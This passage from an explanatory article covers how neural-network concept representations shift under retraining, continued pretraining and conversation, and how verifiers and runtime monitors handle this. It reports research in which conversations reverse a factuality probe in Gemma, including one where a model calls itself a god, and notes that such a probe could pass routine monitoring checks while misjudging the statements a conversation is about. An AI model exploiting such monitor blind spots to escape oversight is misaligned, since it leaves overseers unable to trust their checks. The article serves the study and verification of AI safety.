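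The modest accuracy gains from both training runs make a mismatch more plausible. According to the model card, the GRPO run raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.3% to 60.7%. The run by Tang and colleagues raised accuracy on problems from the same collection from 51.2% to 53.6%. It would be surprising if one run rotated the activations by 41 degrees while the other left the axes almost unchanged. Repeating Nabi's measurements on both releases would settle the question.

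A concept's region can change shape even if the axes stay still. In the GRPO run by Tang and colleagues, the examples of "minute" as a unit of time moved closer to their axis in the final layer, with the largest distance falling from 0.711 to 0.594. Most of the other 17 mathematical concepts hardly changed. The method can also detect large movements. When Tang and colleagues trained an image model from scratch, the axes in its final block moved by about 0.65 to 0.87 between the tenth and last passes through the data.

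### Forgetting during further pretraining

Developers also update language models by continuing to pretrain them on new text. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They took facts about 1,000 real concepts, such as that a dog can run, and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones. They trained models on these facts, then on biographies of fictional people, and measured how strongly the models still favored the right completions.

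Some concepts faded far more than others, and those the models had learned most strongly tended to fade the most. Similar concepts also interfered with each other. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, it gave the right completions an average probability of 57.5%, compared with 75.9% when they used the 100 least similar ones.

Yao and colleagues also studied how the network uses each concept by searching for a circuit, a small part of the network that could produce the right completions almost as well as the whole. Concepts with denser circuits tended to be forgotten more, though the correlation was moderate, about 0.4 to 0.5 in the four models. They then used circuit density to choose which old examples to repeat during further training. In a test on recent real-world facts, GPT-2 Large retained 1.9% accuracy when they repeated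 nothing, 60.9% when they repeated a random tenth of the concepts, and 69.2% when they repeated the tenth with the densest circuits.

These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting in most categories after further training, and slightly less in larger models. Both studies test whether a model can still complete or answer something. A model could pass such a test even if the circuit it uses has changed, and a probe trained on the old activations could stop working while the circuit stays intact.

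### A concept that reverses during a conversation

In all the cases so far, training changed the weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found large changes in representations while the weights stayed fixed. The Google DeepMind team worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model.

The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, they gave the model both answers in turn and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Because the model processed both answers, the probe could measure how it represented each one, not only the one it would have chosen.

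The margin summarises the results. It is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. If "No" is the factual answer and scores 2 while "Yes" scores −2, that question contributes 4. If a conversation changes the score for "No" to −1 and the score for "Yes" to 1, the question contributes −2, and the probe now rates the false answer as more factual.

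Lampinen and colleagues reversed the first version of the probe by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few examples, the probe rated false answers as factual, even for science questions on which it had previously separated true and false answers cleanly. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The probes had apparently learned something closer to the answer the model was supposed to give than to the true answer. The two are the same in ordinary use, so ordinary test questions could not distinguish them.

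Lampinen and colleagues then trained a new factuality probe on examples with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that it had to find a direction that works in both cases. They tested this stronger probe on two existing conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers gave Gemma both conversations as if it had produced them.

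For questions related to the conversation, the margin became negative in both cases. For example, the probe at first rated "No" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but by the end it rated "Yes" higher. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. The factual answers to questions about consciousness are disputable, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation, where the answers are less ambiguous.

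A similar reversal occurred when the consciousness conversation was held with Gemma itself, so it was not an artefact of using someone else's text. The reversal also appeared in other model families, and in nearly all layers from about a third of the way through the network. In a scripted debate between two models, one arguing that they are conscious and the other that they are not, the representation swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story.

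They also tested steering, which adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activations to push the output one way or the other. The same push could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A developer who tests steering towards factual answers only on short prompts might therefore get a different result later in a conversation.

### Did the meaning change, or was the name wrong?

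Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the direction might always have meant something like "what this character would treat as true", which would fit the science questions, the debate and the reversal. In that case, the label "factuality" was wrong from the beginning, but the error didn't show up with short prompts.

This description is at least as natural in logical terms, because with fixed weights the probe's score is a fixed function of the whole text, including the conversation so far. The probe's name was accurate on the texts the researchers had tested but inaccurate on others, as the name "red light" would be for a concept that also responds to pedestrians. Like the concept comparisons described earlier for image models, a rule that refers to such a probe would need an input set, which here would have to include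 conversation histories.

The fault is hard to notice because the science questions stay stable. Suppose a developer uses the probe to watch for false statements and checks it every few messages with basic science questions. The probe would pass these checks while misjudging the statements the conversation is about.

### What an update does to a proof

A certificate covers one set of weights, so it no longer applies once the manufacturer changes any of them. Some parts of a proof still hold, however. The theorem that the crosswind car stays on the road applies to any controller that satisfies the stated condition, so only the proof that the network satisfies it needs to be repeated. A layer like CASPER's guarantees that any network's outputs follow the rules, including after an update, but it doesn't prevent the concepts' meanings from changing.

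Where a proof does depend on the weights, verifiers can compare the old and new networks directly, a method called differential verification. Bollig's small network again shows how. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the old version computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂,

and the earlier proof showed that y never exceeds 1, comfortably within the limit of 1.2. Suppose retraining changes one weight, so that the new version computes

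y′ = ReLU(1.05x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

If a verifier calculates an interval for each network separately, it gets 0 to 2 for y and 0 to 2.05 for y′, and these intervals alone allow the outputs to differ by as much as 2.05. A differential verifier tracks the difference at each step. The inputs to the ReLU differ by 0.05x₁, which lies between 0 and 0.05. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, and the x₂ terms cancel, so y′ is between 0 and 0.05 higher than y, and y′ can't exceed 1.05. Together, the old proof and this calculation prove the rule for the new network.

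If the margin is too small for that, the verifier can still reuse the structure of the old proof. The old certificate split the problem into two cases and assigned weights to the constraints in each. The case in which the ReLU outputs 0 needs no new weights. In the other case, adding the old constraints with weights of 1 now leaves −0.2 + 0.05x₁, so x₁ no longer cancels. Raising the weight on 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 from 1 to 1.05 removes x₁ and leaves −0.15, again a contradiction. On a large network, searching for useful splits takes much of the time, so reusing the old ones can save a lot of work if they still suit the network's new weights.

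Both methods work best when the update is small and each neuron keeps its role. If training swaps two neurons along with all their connections, the network computes the same function, but there are large differences when the two versions are compared neuron by neuron. A rotation of the kind Nabi reports would cause the same problem. The verifier would first need to work out how the old activations correspond to the new ones.

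### Monitoring a running system

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it operates. It can check whether the current outputs satisfy a rule, or whether the current input resembles those covered by a proof. For example, if a verifier has proved a rule for all activations inside a region, the monitor can test whether each new activation is inside it and switch to a backup controller if it isn't. This works without predicting which inputs will occur, but the backup has to be safe and the switch has to happen in time.

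The region's shape matters a lot. Tang and colleagues, who didn't design their regions for monitoring, fitted different shapes to 50 examples of a concept and measured how many new examples each shape covered. A box, with a lower and an upper limit for every number in the activation, covered only 1.2%, so a monitor using this box would raise an alarm on almost every new example. Their own shape, a cone with limits on the vectors' length, covered 94.3%.

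But a region that accepts nearly all examples of a concept may accept nearly everything else too. For the visual concepts in Qwen2-VL, the cones accepted images without the concept almost as often as images with it. Such a monitor could detect very unusual activations, but it couldn't confirm that "red light" still means a red light. Tighter regions were more selective but also rejected more genuine examples.

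### What a stability theorem would have to say

A provable stability property must name the versions or contexts it compares, the inputs it covers, how someone reads the concept and how much change it allows. For an update to a network with a concept output c, it could be

for every x in X, |c_new(x) − c_old(x)| ≤ ε.

Checking this property requires comparing the system only with itself, so nobody has to define a red light in pixels. A differential verifier could in principle prove the property if the network is small enough for such tools to handle.

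For a conversation, a matching property might require a factuality probe to classify every statement whose truth doesn't depend on the preceding messages the same way with and without them. This would include "Sound can travel through a vacuum" but not "you asked me about chakras." Lampinen and colleagues have in effect found counterexamples to this property for Gemma. Proving it for another language model would mean covering every permitted conversation, which exact methods can't do at that scale.

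Neither property requires the system to use the concept. Another condition could require that changing the concept from "no" to "yes", with everything else held fixed, makes the car brake. A hybrid system can satisfy this by design if its fixed rules alone choose the action from the concepts. In a language model, a concept direction is not guaranteed to affect the output.

None of these properties shows that a concept was right to begin with, but the first can let older evidence apply to a new network. Suppose the old network gave "red light" a score of at least 0.7 on every labelled image of a red light, and a proof shows that the score changes by at most 0.1 on a set that contains all those images. The new network then scores at least 0.6 on each of them, and the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat that test. The test didn't include the new city's traffic lights, so they still need labels.
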